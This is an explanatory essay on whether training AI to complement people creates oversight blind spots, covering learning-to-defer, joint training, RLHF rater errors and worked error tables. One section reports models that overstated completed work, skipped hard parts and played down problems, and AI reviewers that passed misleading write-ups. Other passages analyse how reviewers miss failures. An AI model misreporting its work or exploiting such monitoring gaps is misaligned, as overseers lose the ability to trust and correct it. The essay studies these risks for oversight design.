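# Oversight blind spots when AI is trained to complement people rather than imitate them

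## What it means for AI to complement people, and what checking its work requires

Developers can train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to imitate what people do, or to complement people by doing well what they do badly, so that people and the system together perform better than either would alone. Economists and machine-learning researchers have both argued for aiming at joint performance. But someone still has to check the system's work, and if the system mostly does tasks that people do badly, its overseers may be badly placed to notice its mistakes.

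### Imitation and complementing

Imitation means training an AI to reproduce what people do or say, including their mistakes. Suppose an engineer records thousands of hours of ordinary motorway driving and trains a system to predict where drivers look and when they change lanes. Drivers check their mirrors and glance over a shoulder, but they occasionally miss a car just behind them. The system will change lanes much as they do, so it will occasionally pull out into another car, as some of the recorded drivers did.

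Suppose instead that the engineer fits a radar to the rear bumper and trains the system on lane changes that went wrong, so that it warns the driver when they are about to miss something. This is complementing, which means training or choosing an AI for how well it performs together with people, so that it is strong where they are weak. The driver and radar achieve complementarity if together they avoid more collisions than either would alone. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between car features: an automatic transmission does a job in the driver's place, while safety systems help the driver monitor blind spots and prevent skids.

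Checking is hard even in this case, because the warning light covers the part of the road the driver sees worst. When the light stays dark, the driver can either trust it or turn and look. The engineer fitted the radar because drivers don't reliably turn and look.

An AI can complement people without anyone having trained it to. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired Maia, a chess engine that copies the moves of human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The simulated team showed a high potential for synergy, at least in principle, although Leela had trained without a partner. Shoresh took the idea from tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, in which teams of a human and a chess program beat the best humans and the best programs playing alone. The human players reported that they could find things they did better than their program, even though the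 program was stronger overall.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mix the two aims. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of human text, which is almost pure imitation. A University of New Mexico explainer gives the example of a message from someone overwhelmed at work. After only this first stage, a model would continue the message as if it were writing it, and it needs further training to behave like an assistant. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes that further training, which includes learning from people's preferences between answers and then reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on tasks whose results a program can check.

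The later stages of training allow a model to go beyond the people whose writing it learned from. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Wei compares the model to a pupil, who has to imitate first but must learn from his own attempts if he wants to beat the teacher. How far a model gets depends on the task. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that if an automatic process can score each attempt, a model can practise the task and may pass the top experts; if not, progress has to come from lucky generalisation or from weaker means "like imitation". So the same model can closely copy human habits in one task and far exceed any human in another. As usually described, none of these stages measures how well a person and the model do together.

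### Three meanings of the word

A machine learning model can be trained to complement people. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) proposes that, because a model of limited capacity cannot get everything right, it should use that capacity on the cases people find hard and refer others to a person. The resulting model need not be the most accurate one on its own. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a related finding by the researcher Moehring that a slightly weaker AI can make for a better team if it learned from information the person does not have. This is because people tend to count the same evidence twice when they see an AI's answer based on the evidence they used themselves.

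"Complement" can also describe a division of labour that needs no special training. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separate two ways to divide the work of judging AI output. Routing gives each case, or the final decision on it, to either the person or the AI, for instance based on the AI's confidence. Assistance shows a person the AI's answer, evidence or partial work before the person decides. The choice matters for oversight because cases routed to the AI may get no human review, while a person who gets assistance looks at every case but may simply adopt the AI's suggestion.

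Economists use "complement" in another sense, which Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) adopt in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. A technology complements labour if it makes human work more productive and tends to raise wages and employment, and it substitutes for labour if it does the work in people's place. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) traces the pull towards imitation back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a human's. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) want researchers to score AI systems on tasks that people and AI solve jointly, so that development turns towards augmenting workers. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and object to the convention of counting a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline.

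An AI can be a complement in one of these senses but not in another. A program that drafts letters as a junior clerk would is an imitator, but it may still raise the value of the senior clerk who corrects and signs them. A scanner tuned to find the tumours that radiologists miss is a complement by training, but it could raise or lower radiologists' pay. The worry about oversight concerns training and the division of labour, because those determine which cases the AI handles. Economics matters to oversight because checking is also human work that someone has to pay for.

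### Doing and checking

Checking, which economists call verification, means finding out whether a finished piece of work is right. It can be far easier than doing the work. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but someone who could never have solved it can check a completed grid in a couple of minutes. They only need to make sure that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged.

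A forecast of a city's population in 2060 is hard to make and also hard to check. A careful reader can find arithmetic errors or implausible assumptions, but a forecast with neither may still be badly wrong, and the outcome won't be known for decades. If the forecast is a probability, even the outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A 70 per cent chance of growth is compatible with both growth and decline, so we would need a long run of such forecasts to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

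Plenty of work lies between these cases. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet anyone could invent in a sentence would take years to test. *The Future of Facts* (2026) says the gap between producing and checking has different sources. For facts, it is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list; for computational problems, it comes from the structure of the problem; and for matters of taste, there is no objective measure. For this reason, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* rejects treating "hard to verify" as a single category.

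Checking work is not always easier than doing it. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. This example has limited practical relevance because a customer can reject any program whose behaviour is not obvious. The customer loses that option when they cannot understand any of the good solutions available.

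People check work in roughly four ways. The most common is to read it, which is quick but catches only the errors that the reader knows enough to recognise, so a plausible error gets through. Redoing the work depends less on spotting errors, but it takes as much effort as the original job and requires somebody able to do that job. It also misses errors that both attempts share. The degree to which people and an AI are wrong on the same cases is their error overlap, and the higher it is, the fewer of the AI's errors a person will find by redoing its work.

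An automatic test can do better than either. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, lists everyday examples: running the code, checking a sum with a calculator, clicking a link to see whether the page exists, or giving a formal proof to a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. People can often prepare the test in advance, as Wei notes of answer keys and test cases for programming exercises. But a test covers only what its author thought of. Clicking a link, for example, can confirm that the page exists but not that it supports the claim.

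If none of those checks is possible, people can wait for the outcome. They judge forecasts and diets this way, and also what researchers call taste, the ability to pick research ideas that turn out to matter. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that taste can be judged only by time and real-world impact. On the motorway, a driver who turns to look is redoing the radar's work, while one who pulls out and hears a horn has waited for the outcome.

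All four methods seek ground truth, which is the correct answer as established by a source more reliable than the person or AI being judged. That source can be another person. In the medical experiment by Wilder and colleagues, ground truth was the verdict of an expert pathologist with unlimited time to study each tissue slide, while the human judgments the team had to work with came from pathologists under realistic time pressure.

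### Oversight in use and in training

Oversight is the monitoring and correcting of an AI during training, testing and use. It includes all these stages because a failure at any one of them carries over into later systems, according to Xu, Dahmani and colleagues in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Checking is part of oversight, but an overseer needs more than the ability to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes an effective overseer as someone who has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in a fit state to act and wants to do the job properly. The knowledge requirement is especially hard to meet when AI complements people, and that knowledge may shrink over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that relying on AI can erode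 the expertise needed to oversee it.

If human raters miss an error during training, the model can learn to repeat it, whereas an error that an overseer misses in use harms the case at hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score a model's answers, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Training therefore rewards correctness only as far as raters can recognize it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters who cannot fully follow an answer may mark it down even if it is correct and insightful, or reward it if it is wrong but looks convincing. Both mistakes work against training AI to complement people, because where people are wrong, the model loses reward for being right and gains it for sounding right.

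Collecting more ratings does not necessarily help. Suppose raters choose between a correct answer and a convincing wrong one, and pick the correct one 90% of the time on easy questions but only 40% of the time on hard ones. More comparisons average out the mistakes on easy questions, but on hard questions they reinforce the preference for the wrong answer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. This suppresses high-scoring gibberish, but fluent errors that raters sincerely prefer are a different problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger when raters judge long, complex outputs under time pressure, because the AI learns from their errors of judgment.

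Finished models show some sign of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that overstated what they had done, skipped the harder parts of a job and played down problems, mostly on large tasks that no program could easily check. It attributes the pattern mainly to the way developers grade such tasks in training. The evidence is one user's experience on unusually hard projects with two Anthropic models that have since been replaced, and the explanation is inferred from the models' behaviour. The essay gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, but predicted that similar ones would persist wherever checking is very difficult.

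### The worry as an argument

The case against complementing, from the standpoint of oversight, has three premises:

1. Complementing moves AI work to the cases that people do badly.
2. People check badly what they do badly.
3. Nothing else checks that work.

If all of them hold, complementing creates oversight blind spots, which are classes of cases where the AI acts and its overseers would probably miss its errors. The concern is that nobody can tell how many errors remain in these cases or notice if the number starts to grow. The AI doesn't necessarily make more errors there than a person would, and it may make far fewer. Imitation is not a safe alternative, because an AI that has learned people's mistakes will repeat them to overseers who are inclined to make the same ones.

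The premise that AI handles the cases where people are weak comes close to describing the purpose of systems like those of Wilder and colleagues. It is less obviously true of general-purpose language models. If Karpathy is right, these models become strongest at tasks where an automatic process can score their attempts, and people aren't necessarily weak at those tasks.

Whether people are bad at checking what they are bad at doing depends on the task. Checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, whereas a sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Some evidence comes from AI models judging solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a strong correlation, across tasks, between how often models solve a problem and how accurately they judge solutions to it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that in advanced mathematics, three models judged the steps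 of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. A model that approved every step would score exactly its rate of correct steps, so the higher figure suggests some real ability to detect errors, although random guessing would also beat that baseline on problems where most steps are wrong. People may differ from models, and the familiar experience of recognising a name one could not recall suggests that people check some facts better than they recall them.

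Tests, outcomes and other AI systems can also check the work, which challenges the premise that nothing else does. AI reviewers cost the least, but Xu and colleagues caution that they may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, and Redwood Research describes reviewers that accepted a misleading write-up of unfinished work. The premise is also hard to reconcile with training an AI to be right where people are wrong, because the developer needs a source of correct answers. Wilder and colleagues got theirs from the pathologist with unlimited time, but a hospital using such a system would have new slides every day and no one with unlimited time to examine most of them.

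## How training for team performance moves an AI's strengths and errors

The pathology experiment by Wilder and colleagues showed that developers can choose, to some extent, where a model makes its mistakes. The training method improved the model on slides that pathologists tended to misread, but caused new errors on slides that pathologists almost always got right. Later researchers have focused more on routing cases, partly because a large model may need little or no special training to be useful in this way.

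### Training a model around a person

In Wilder and colleagues' set-up, a model sees each case first and either answers alone or asks a person. The team's score is the value of its final answer, minus a penalty *c* if the model asked. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and *c* is 0.1, asking raises the expected score only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

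The usual way to build such a team is to train the model to be as accurate as possible alone, freeze it, and then work out when to ask. Wilder and colleagues trained both parts together. For each case the system produces a number *q* between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly it leans towards asking. The training procedure mixes the person's recorded answer with the model's answer in those proportions, and scores the mixture:

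loss = error of [*q* × person's answer + (1 − *q*) × model's answer] + *c* × *q*

The mixture exists only during training. In use, the system either gives the model's answer or asks the person and adopts theirs.

Training adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, so its effect on a case depends on how much the loss would fall if the model got better at that case. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%. If the person is right, the mixture puts 95% on the correct label, and raising the model's figure to 60% lifts the mixture to 96%. Under the common logarithmic loss, this lowers the loss by about 0.01. If the person is wrong, the same improvement lifts the mixture from 5% to 6% and lowers the loss by about 0.18, the same reduction as if the model were training alone. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to improve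 where it would ask a person who would be right, and full pressure where the person would be wrong. If the model can't get everything right, training will end up neglecting the cases people handle well.

Wilder and colleagues tried this loss with two designs. One learns directly when to ask the person. The other estimates how likely each answer is, what the person would probably say and how much that would change the estimate, then asks if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. The first test used Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The person's answer was a single volunteer's label, and ground truth was the consensus of more than 30. Joint training generally matched or beat the two-step method. For one of the less common classes, the jointly trained model made more errors alone than the two-step model did, but fewer once it could ask the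 volunteer.

The second test was to spot breast cancer that had spread, using 127 images of lymph-node tissue. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the pathologists' errors and found a region that contained 10% of the slides but over 68% of the errors. In that region, the conventionally trained model had an error rate of 0.29, and joint training reduced it to zero. In another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect, the jointly trained model made more errors than the conventionally trained one.

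Ten per cent of 127 slides is about 13, so the fall from 0.29 to zero amounts to roughly four slides. Training substantially changed where the model's errors fell, but the benefit to the team was small, at about 2% of the total loss. The shift in errors may matter more for oversight, because a hospital that looked only at the team's overall score would hardly notice it.

### What remains of the effect in large models

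The gains from joint training shrank as the models grew, because a larger model has fewer errors to trade off. In the design that weighs the value of asking, joint training cut the loss on galaxies by an average of 39% for a network with one layer, but by about 9% for a network with two. On the slides, the average gain was 4.5% with one layer, 1.8% with two layers and 20 hidden units, and almost nothing with 50 hidden units. Some of the benefit returned when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. Joint training had made almost no difference to larger models when the two errors counted equally, but now made a difference of up to 10%, because it again mattered which errors the model avoided.

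Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved a version of the capacity result. They measure the richness of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the family can label in every possible way. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the models that answer and *r* that of the rules that decide when to ask. For tasks with two possible answers and the best-chosen families of that richness, the worst-case gap in error between joint and two-step training lies between 1/(*d* + 1) and *r*/*d*. With *d* = 9 and *r* = 3, two-step training could raise the team's error by between 10 and 33 percentage points. With *d* in the millions and a simple rule for asking, the gap is close to zero.

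Charusaie and colleagues point out that even with a large model, the best team may still hand some cases to a person, for instance because a doctor has read the patient's notes and the model has only the X-ray. The theorem shows only that developers don't need to know about the person while training a large model, and it assumes perfect training on unlimited data. Even models with billions of parameters learn from a finite set of examples and rewards, and developers have to choose which tasks to collect them for. That choice could concentrate a large model's strengths much as the joint loss did in a small one, although neither paper tests this.

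*Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) calls it impractical to adapt a trillion-parameter network to one human expert, and suggests choosing experts to suit the model instead. It speculates that a mathematics team should test job candidates only on problems that need ingenuity, because the model is most likely to get those wrong.

Size alone doesn't guarantee that a model's errors differ from people's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that language models and human forecasters tend to err in the same direction. Asking the models to look for factors others had missed reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder want developers to train explicitly for complementary information. *ComplLLM* (2026) takes a step in that direction by fine-tuning language models to find and explain useful signals, unused by existing decisions, in a text.

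### Moving the cases instead of the model

Even if the model stays as it is, the routing of cases between it and a person can be trained. In this approach, called learning to defer, a system learns both to answer and to recognise when it should hand a case to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper on classifiers that may decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a model of what the person would do. Two years later, Mozannar and Sontag derived a loss that is practical to minimise and has the same best solution as minimising the number of errors the team makes.

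In the best solution, the model gives the most probable label for each case, and the system hands the case to the person if their chance of being right is at least as high as that label's probability. Only the handover rule depends on the person, so the ideal model is the same whoever it works with.

This refines the first premise of the worry about oversight, that complementing people moves AI work to the cases they do badly. Under ideal routing, the AI takes every case where it is more likely than the person to be right. These needn't be hard cases. If the AI is right 99% of the time on some kind of case and the person is right 98% of the time, the AI will take it. But if the AI's accuracy varies less from case to case than the person's does, the AI will tend to take the cases people find hard and leave them the ones they find easy.

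Much of the work since then has dealt with practical obstacles. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage version that learns only the routing and leaves the models fixed, which suits organisations that can use a finished model but not retrain it. The "expert" who receives a hard case may be a human specialist or a larger model, and if it is a model, no person sees the case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that systems trained with one group of experts work poorly with new ones, and that adapting them usually takes large amounts of labelled data on how people behave. Its method instead generates artificial labels from a few demonstrations, so the routing is based partly on a guess about what the human expert can do.

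People also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases to someone whose performance is getting worse. On three tasks with simulated experts, it beat versions that ignored time. In two of those tasks, the experts' decline followed the records of real people.

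The system learns about the person only from cases it hands over, and only if someone later establishes the right answer. Mou and colleagues also assume that the task stays the same. For oversight, a decline in the AI on the cases it keeps is more worrying than a decline in the person, because a log of the person's answers would contain no evidence of it.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) offer a partial safeguard in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. Their system chooses actions, such as the interest rate on a small loan, and they train it jointly with the routing that assigns each case to the AI or a person. They add a detector that sends cases unlike the training data to a person, reasoning that people often cope better with novelty. This should help if the AI fails on new kinds of customers, but it won't help if the AI fails on customers who look just like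 those in the training data.

### When the person keeps the final say

Training for team performance also matters under assistance, because it can take into account which answers the person will bother to check.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case. Suppose a right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and the effort of solving the case takes away half a point. A person who never errs should then accept any recommendation in which the AI is at least 75% confident, provided its confidence matches its accuracy. Below 75%, the AI's accuracy makes no difference to the team because the person will solve the case anyway.

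Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score under this rule. Compared with ordinary training, the classifiers gave up accuracy below the confidence threshold and produced more confident answers above it. For a linear model predicting deaths in hospital, the expected score rose by 0.066, but the score counted from actual decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.765. Only the expected score gives extra credit for putting more probability on the right answer. So training moved more of the AI's answers into the region where nobody checks them, without improving the score from actual decisions. Bansal and colleagues warn that a policy of accepting confident answers without further thought "can be dangerous" in real settings.

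Real people don't follow a fixed threshold, and an AI that often contradicts them may lose their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models people who follow their own judgment when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, the chance that they adopt the AI's answer equals the rate at which it agrees with them on the confident cases. Suppose people err on 40% of the cases they feel unsure about, and the AI errs on 5% of them. If the AI agrees with them on 90% of the confident cases, they adopt its advice on 90% of the unsure ones and err on 8.5% of the unsure ones overall. If it agrees on only 70%, perhaps because it is often wrong there, their error rate on the unsure cases rises to 15.5%.

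A single model trained to complement people therefore risks losing the influence that makes it useful. Amin and colleagues propose two models, one that imitates people where they are confident and one that complements them where they aren't, with a rule for switching between them. On a benchmark built from records of human accuracy and confidence, this raised the team's accuracy by up to 9% over a single model trained for its own accuracy.

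Using two models weakens oversight in a way the accuracy figure doesn't measure. People would form their opinion of the AI from the first model's answers, on cases where they feel able to judge it, and then rely on the second model elsewhere. The second model could get much worse while the first still agreed with people as often as before.

### A thousand cases

A made-up example shows how these effects add up. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are hard and 900 are easy, and people err on 40% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones. A person working alone would make 58 errors, 40 of them on hard cases, about the same share as in the pathology data. A reviewer who checks the AI's answers misses 40% of its errors on hard cases and 2% on easy ones.

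Suppose an AI trained to complement a person errs on 5% of 100 hard cases and 8% of 900 easy ones. It makes 77 errors, more than the person would. But 72 of them are on easy cases, where the reviewer misses about 1.4. The reviewer also misses 2 of the 5 errors on hard cases, so about 3.4 errors get through.

An imitator errs at human rates, so it makes only 58 errors. If the reviewer would make the same errors, the reviewer misses all 58. If the two err independently, the reviewer misses about 16. The imitator is more accurate than the AI trained to complement people, but it is more dangerous when a person reviews the output.

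The complementing AI could get much worse at hard cases and err on half of them if a hospital buys a new scanner or a developer releases a faulty update.

| | Errors on hard cases (missed) | Errors on easy cases (missed) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, same errors as the reviewer | 40 (40) | 18 (18) | 58 |
| Imitator, independent errors | 40 (16) | 18 (0.4) | 16.4 |
| Complementing AI, reviewer sees everything | 5 (2) | 72 (1.4) | 3.4 |
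| Complementing AI, hard cases go to the AI alone | 5 (5) | 72 (1.4) | 6.4 |
| Complementing AI after the failure, reviewer sees everything | 50 (20) | 72 (1.4) | 21.4 |
| Complementing AI after the failure, hard cases go to the AI alone | 50 (50) | 72 (1.4) | 51.4 |

Before the failure, leaving the hard cases to the AI looks reasonable. It saves the reviewer a tenth of the work, the part they do worst, and lets through three more errors in a thousand cases. After the failure, all 50 errors on hard cases get through. The reviewer's corrections look the same as before because they all concern easy cases.

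Even a reviewer who sees every case may not notice the failure quickly, because their false alarms obscure the rise in AI errors. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the reviewer works out each answer independently and objects whenever the AI disagrees. On the hard cases, they used to object 41 times, 3 times because the AI was wrong and 38 times because they were. After the failure they object 50 times, 30 times because the AI is wrong and 20 times because they are. The AI's errors have increased tenfold, but objections have risen by only about a fifth. Chance alone would typically move the number of objections by about five from one batch to the next, so a single batch would be weak evidence that anything had changed. If the AI began to fail on half of the easy cases instead, objections there would jump from about 87 to 450.

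So training an AI to complement people can reduce the errors that reviewers ordinarily miss while making a later failure harder to see. How much harder depends on what other checks are available. Someone who could establish the true answers to just ten hard cases would expect to find five errors after the failure, compared with one in every twenty cases before it.

The figures make review look better in one respect, because they count an error as dealt with once the reviewer objects. This assumes that an objection leads to something better than the reviewer's own opinion, such as a laboratory test. If the reviewer's answer simply replaced the AI's, the team would make the same 58 errors the reviewer makes alone. Combining two fallible judgments also has limits when nobody is trying to catch a failure.

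### Where the right answers come from

The methods described so far all depend on ground truth. Suppose the developer of a learning-to-defer system had none and treated the judgments of the person who takes the deferred cases as correct. That person would then have an error rate of zero by definition. If deferring carried no penalty, the best rule would be to defer every case, and a model trained on those judgments would learn to imitate the person.

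A group of people can supply better answers than any one of them. The galaxy consensus removes individual volunteers' slips but preserves any mistake that most of them share. A model trained on it complements a single volunteer but still imitates the group. In Gao and colleagues' loan example, the answers come from outcomes, which depend less on opinion but are incomplete. A lender's records show the profit only at the rate it offered. If its staff always offered one type of customer the same rate, the data can't show whether that was a mistake.

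These experiments therefore can't show how well training an AI to complement people works when there is no better standard than the overseers' own judgment. They also measure how accurate the team's answers are, mostly using recorded or simulated human decisions, and no one in them looks for the AI's mistakes.

### Proposing ideas that scientists would miss

Scientific hypotheses are especially hard to check against ground truth, because nobody knows the right answers for discoveries that haven't been made yet. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two bodies of research that hardly anyone was reading together. One linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to the viscosity of blood, and the other reported that fish oil lowers that viscosity. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and experiments later supported the idea.

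Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, set out to automate such leaps. They developed the method further in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022). It starts from a map that connects the authors of each paper with the materials and properties the paper mentions. If the path on this map from a drug to a disease is short, some scientist or group of colleagues probably knows about both. If the path is long, nobody is likely to connect them. A second measure, plausibility, depends on how closely the literature associates the words for the two. The method ranks candidates by a weighted sum:

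score = β × distance from scientists + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

When β is negative, the method imitates scientists by favouring ideas within their reach, and when it is positive, the method favours plausible ideas beyond their reach. At zero, the choice depends only on plausibility, and at either extreme it doesn't depend on plausibility at all.

In drug research, it is easy to score how well a model imitates scientists. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), related models that follow the distribution of scientists each picked 50 existing drugs as candidates against COVID-19, using only papers from before 2020. Within a year, 36 to 38% of their picks were in clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method that used only the text of papers. This is an impressive forecast of what researchers would do, but it doesn't show that the drugs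 work, because researchers put a drug into trials when they think it might work, and many of those drugs turn out not to.

The same measure fails for ideas chosen to be out of reach. If the method succeeds, scientists won't make the discoveries for a long time, so a good list of hypotheses and a worthless one may both overlap very little with later publications. Sourati and Evans used later publications only to check that the ideas were out of reach. They gave the method the literature up to 2001 and had it propose 50 candidates for each property at each setting of β. As β rose, fewer of the candidates appeared in later research. For energy-related properties and about 70% of the diseases, those that did appear took longer to do so.

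To judge whether the undiscovered ideas were any good, Sourati and Evans used calculations they had kept out of the ranking. For materials that turn heat into electricity, they used the power factor, computed from quantum mechanics. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's protein targets lie to the proteins involved in the disease, in a network of known interactions. As β rose above zero, the overlap with later discoveries fell sharply, but the average calculated score held up until β reached about 0.4. For some properties, it exceeded the average for published discoveries. Sourati and Evans summarise this with an "expectation gap", which is the average β among promising predictions minus the average β among predictions that matched scientists' later discoveries. The gap was positive for the vast majority of properties, and the most consistently useful settings of β were between 0.2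 and 0.3.

This is decent evidence that scientists crowd into the same areas and leave good candidates unexamined, but much weaker evidence that any particular candidate works. Calculated scores were available for 178 of the 404 properties. All but two of those 178 were diseases, for which closeness in a protein network is only a hint that a drug would have any effect. Although the calculations don't depend on where scientists are looking, they do rest on accepted theory, so an idea that was valuable because the theory was wrong would score badly.

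These hypotheses do show that people can still check work they would not have done themselves. A chemist who would never have picked a compound can still make and measure it. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls such ideas culturally alien, meaning unfamiliar to scientists but understandable. It contrasts them with cognitively alien predictions, which no human scientist could understand. Sourati and Evans look forward to something close to this second kind, such as cocktails of many drugs too complex for people to search through. A trial could still test whether a cocktail worked, but a doctor would learn very little from reading the proposal.

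*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, applies the approach to research on language models, where there is no equivalent of the power factor. It breaks 16,068 papers into 273 recurring ideas and scores every combination of three. One model estimates whether the three ideas could belong in the same paper, and another estimates whether any existing group of authors is in a position to combine them. A language model then writes up the combinations that score high on the first measure and low on the second.

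To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and checked which of its top 10,000 combinations appeared in 2025 papers. When the system ranked combinations by plausibility alone, the list contained 762 of that year's 2,424 combinations, and 29 of those joined ideas that no earlier paper had combined. A moderate preference for ideas out of researchers' reach lowered the total to 453 but raised the number of new combinations to 40. A stronger preference left 31 matches, 16 of them new, and when the preference was set to 0.9, there were no matches. Later papers therefore become a weaker test of the system's quality as it complements researchers more.

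Artiles and colleagues therefore also asked ten raters with postgraduate degrees to judge the ideas. On average, the raters gave the system's ideas the same mark for quality as ideas from Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose language model, although the system covered a far wider range of topics. For larger comparisons, the researchers used another language model as the judge, after testing it on pairs of research reports written by an automated pipeline. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The judge was at least as good as a typical expert at predicting expert opinion, but that is a weak standard when experts disagree so often. Experts' shared opinion may also be least reliable for ideas selected because the field would not have thought of them.

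A search for combinations of ideas that researchers haven't tried may also find some they avoided because they are dangerous. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish these from combinations nobody has thought of. They restrict the method to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and recommend screening its proposals before release.

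## Mathematical limits on combining human and AI judgment

An AI that is strong where people are weak helps a team only if the team follows it on the right cases. A learning-to-defer system learns which cases those are from past answers and ground truth. A doctor who consults an AI usually has less information. She sees its answer, often with a confidence score that she weighs against her own confidence. Several theorems set limits on how well this can work.

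### Why two good confidence scores are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that the human and the AI are both calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the patients they give a 70% chance of disease, 70% have it, and likewise for every other probability they use. A forecaster who knows only the average rate of the disease can be perfectly calibrated by giving that rate for every patient.

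A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them and rounding, or by following the more confident party. Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than both parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

Their proof contains a recipe for building bad cases. Applied to the rule "follow the more confident party", it gives these 18 patients:

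| Patients | Ill? | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/4 | No |
| 1 | No | 2/3 | 0 | No |
| 6 | No | 0 | 1/4 | No |
| 2 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/3 | No |
| 1 | No | 0 | 2/3 | No |
| 6 | No | 1/4 | 0 | No |

The doctor gives three patients a 2/3 probability of being ill, and two of them are. She gives eight others a probability of 1/4, and two of them are ill. None of the seven she rules out is ill, so she is calibrated. The AI is calibrated too. If the doctor and the AI each answer yes whenever their own probability is above 1/2, each is right about 15 patients. The rule gives the answer no for every patient, which is right for 14.

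A team could get all 18 of these patients right if it knew that the patient is ill whenever neither party is certain. But it can't learn this rule from the probabilities alone. Suppose a second clinic has 20 patients. Six have the same mixed forecasts (2/3 from one party and 1/4 from the other), and all six are healthy. One party or the other correctly declares each of the remaining 14 ill with certainty. The doctor and the AI can both still be calibrated, and each would get 16 of the 20 right alone, but the rule from the first clinic would get only 14 right. The team needs to know who tends to be right when the two differ, and it can't learn that from calibration, which describes each party separately.

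The theorem shows that every rule fails in some situation, but it doesn't show that such situations are common. It applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers, and only to deterministic rules that use nothing but the two parties' probabilities. If the score is squared error instead, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

### The exception for obvious errors

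A rule that normally uses one party's judgment can safely switch to the other's when that other party is completely certain. If a calibrated forecaster says 100%, the event always happens, and nothing the other party knows could change that. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes.

High confidence isn't enough, because a 95% forecast may be far too high in the cases where the other party disagrees. If a reviewer is right on 98% of easy yes-or-no cases, and an AI errs on 8% of them independently of the reviewer, then the reviewer is right in 81% of their disagreements. If the AI errs on only 1%, the reviewer is right in just a third of the disagreements, despite being as accurate overall and feeling as confident as before.

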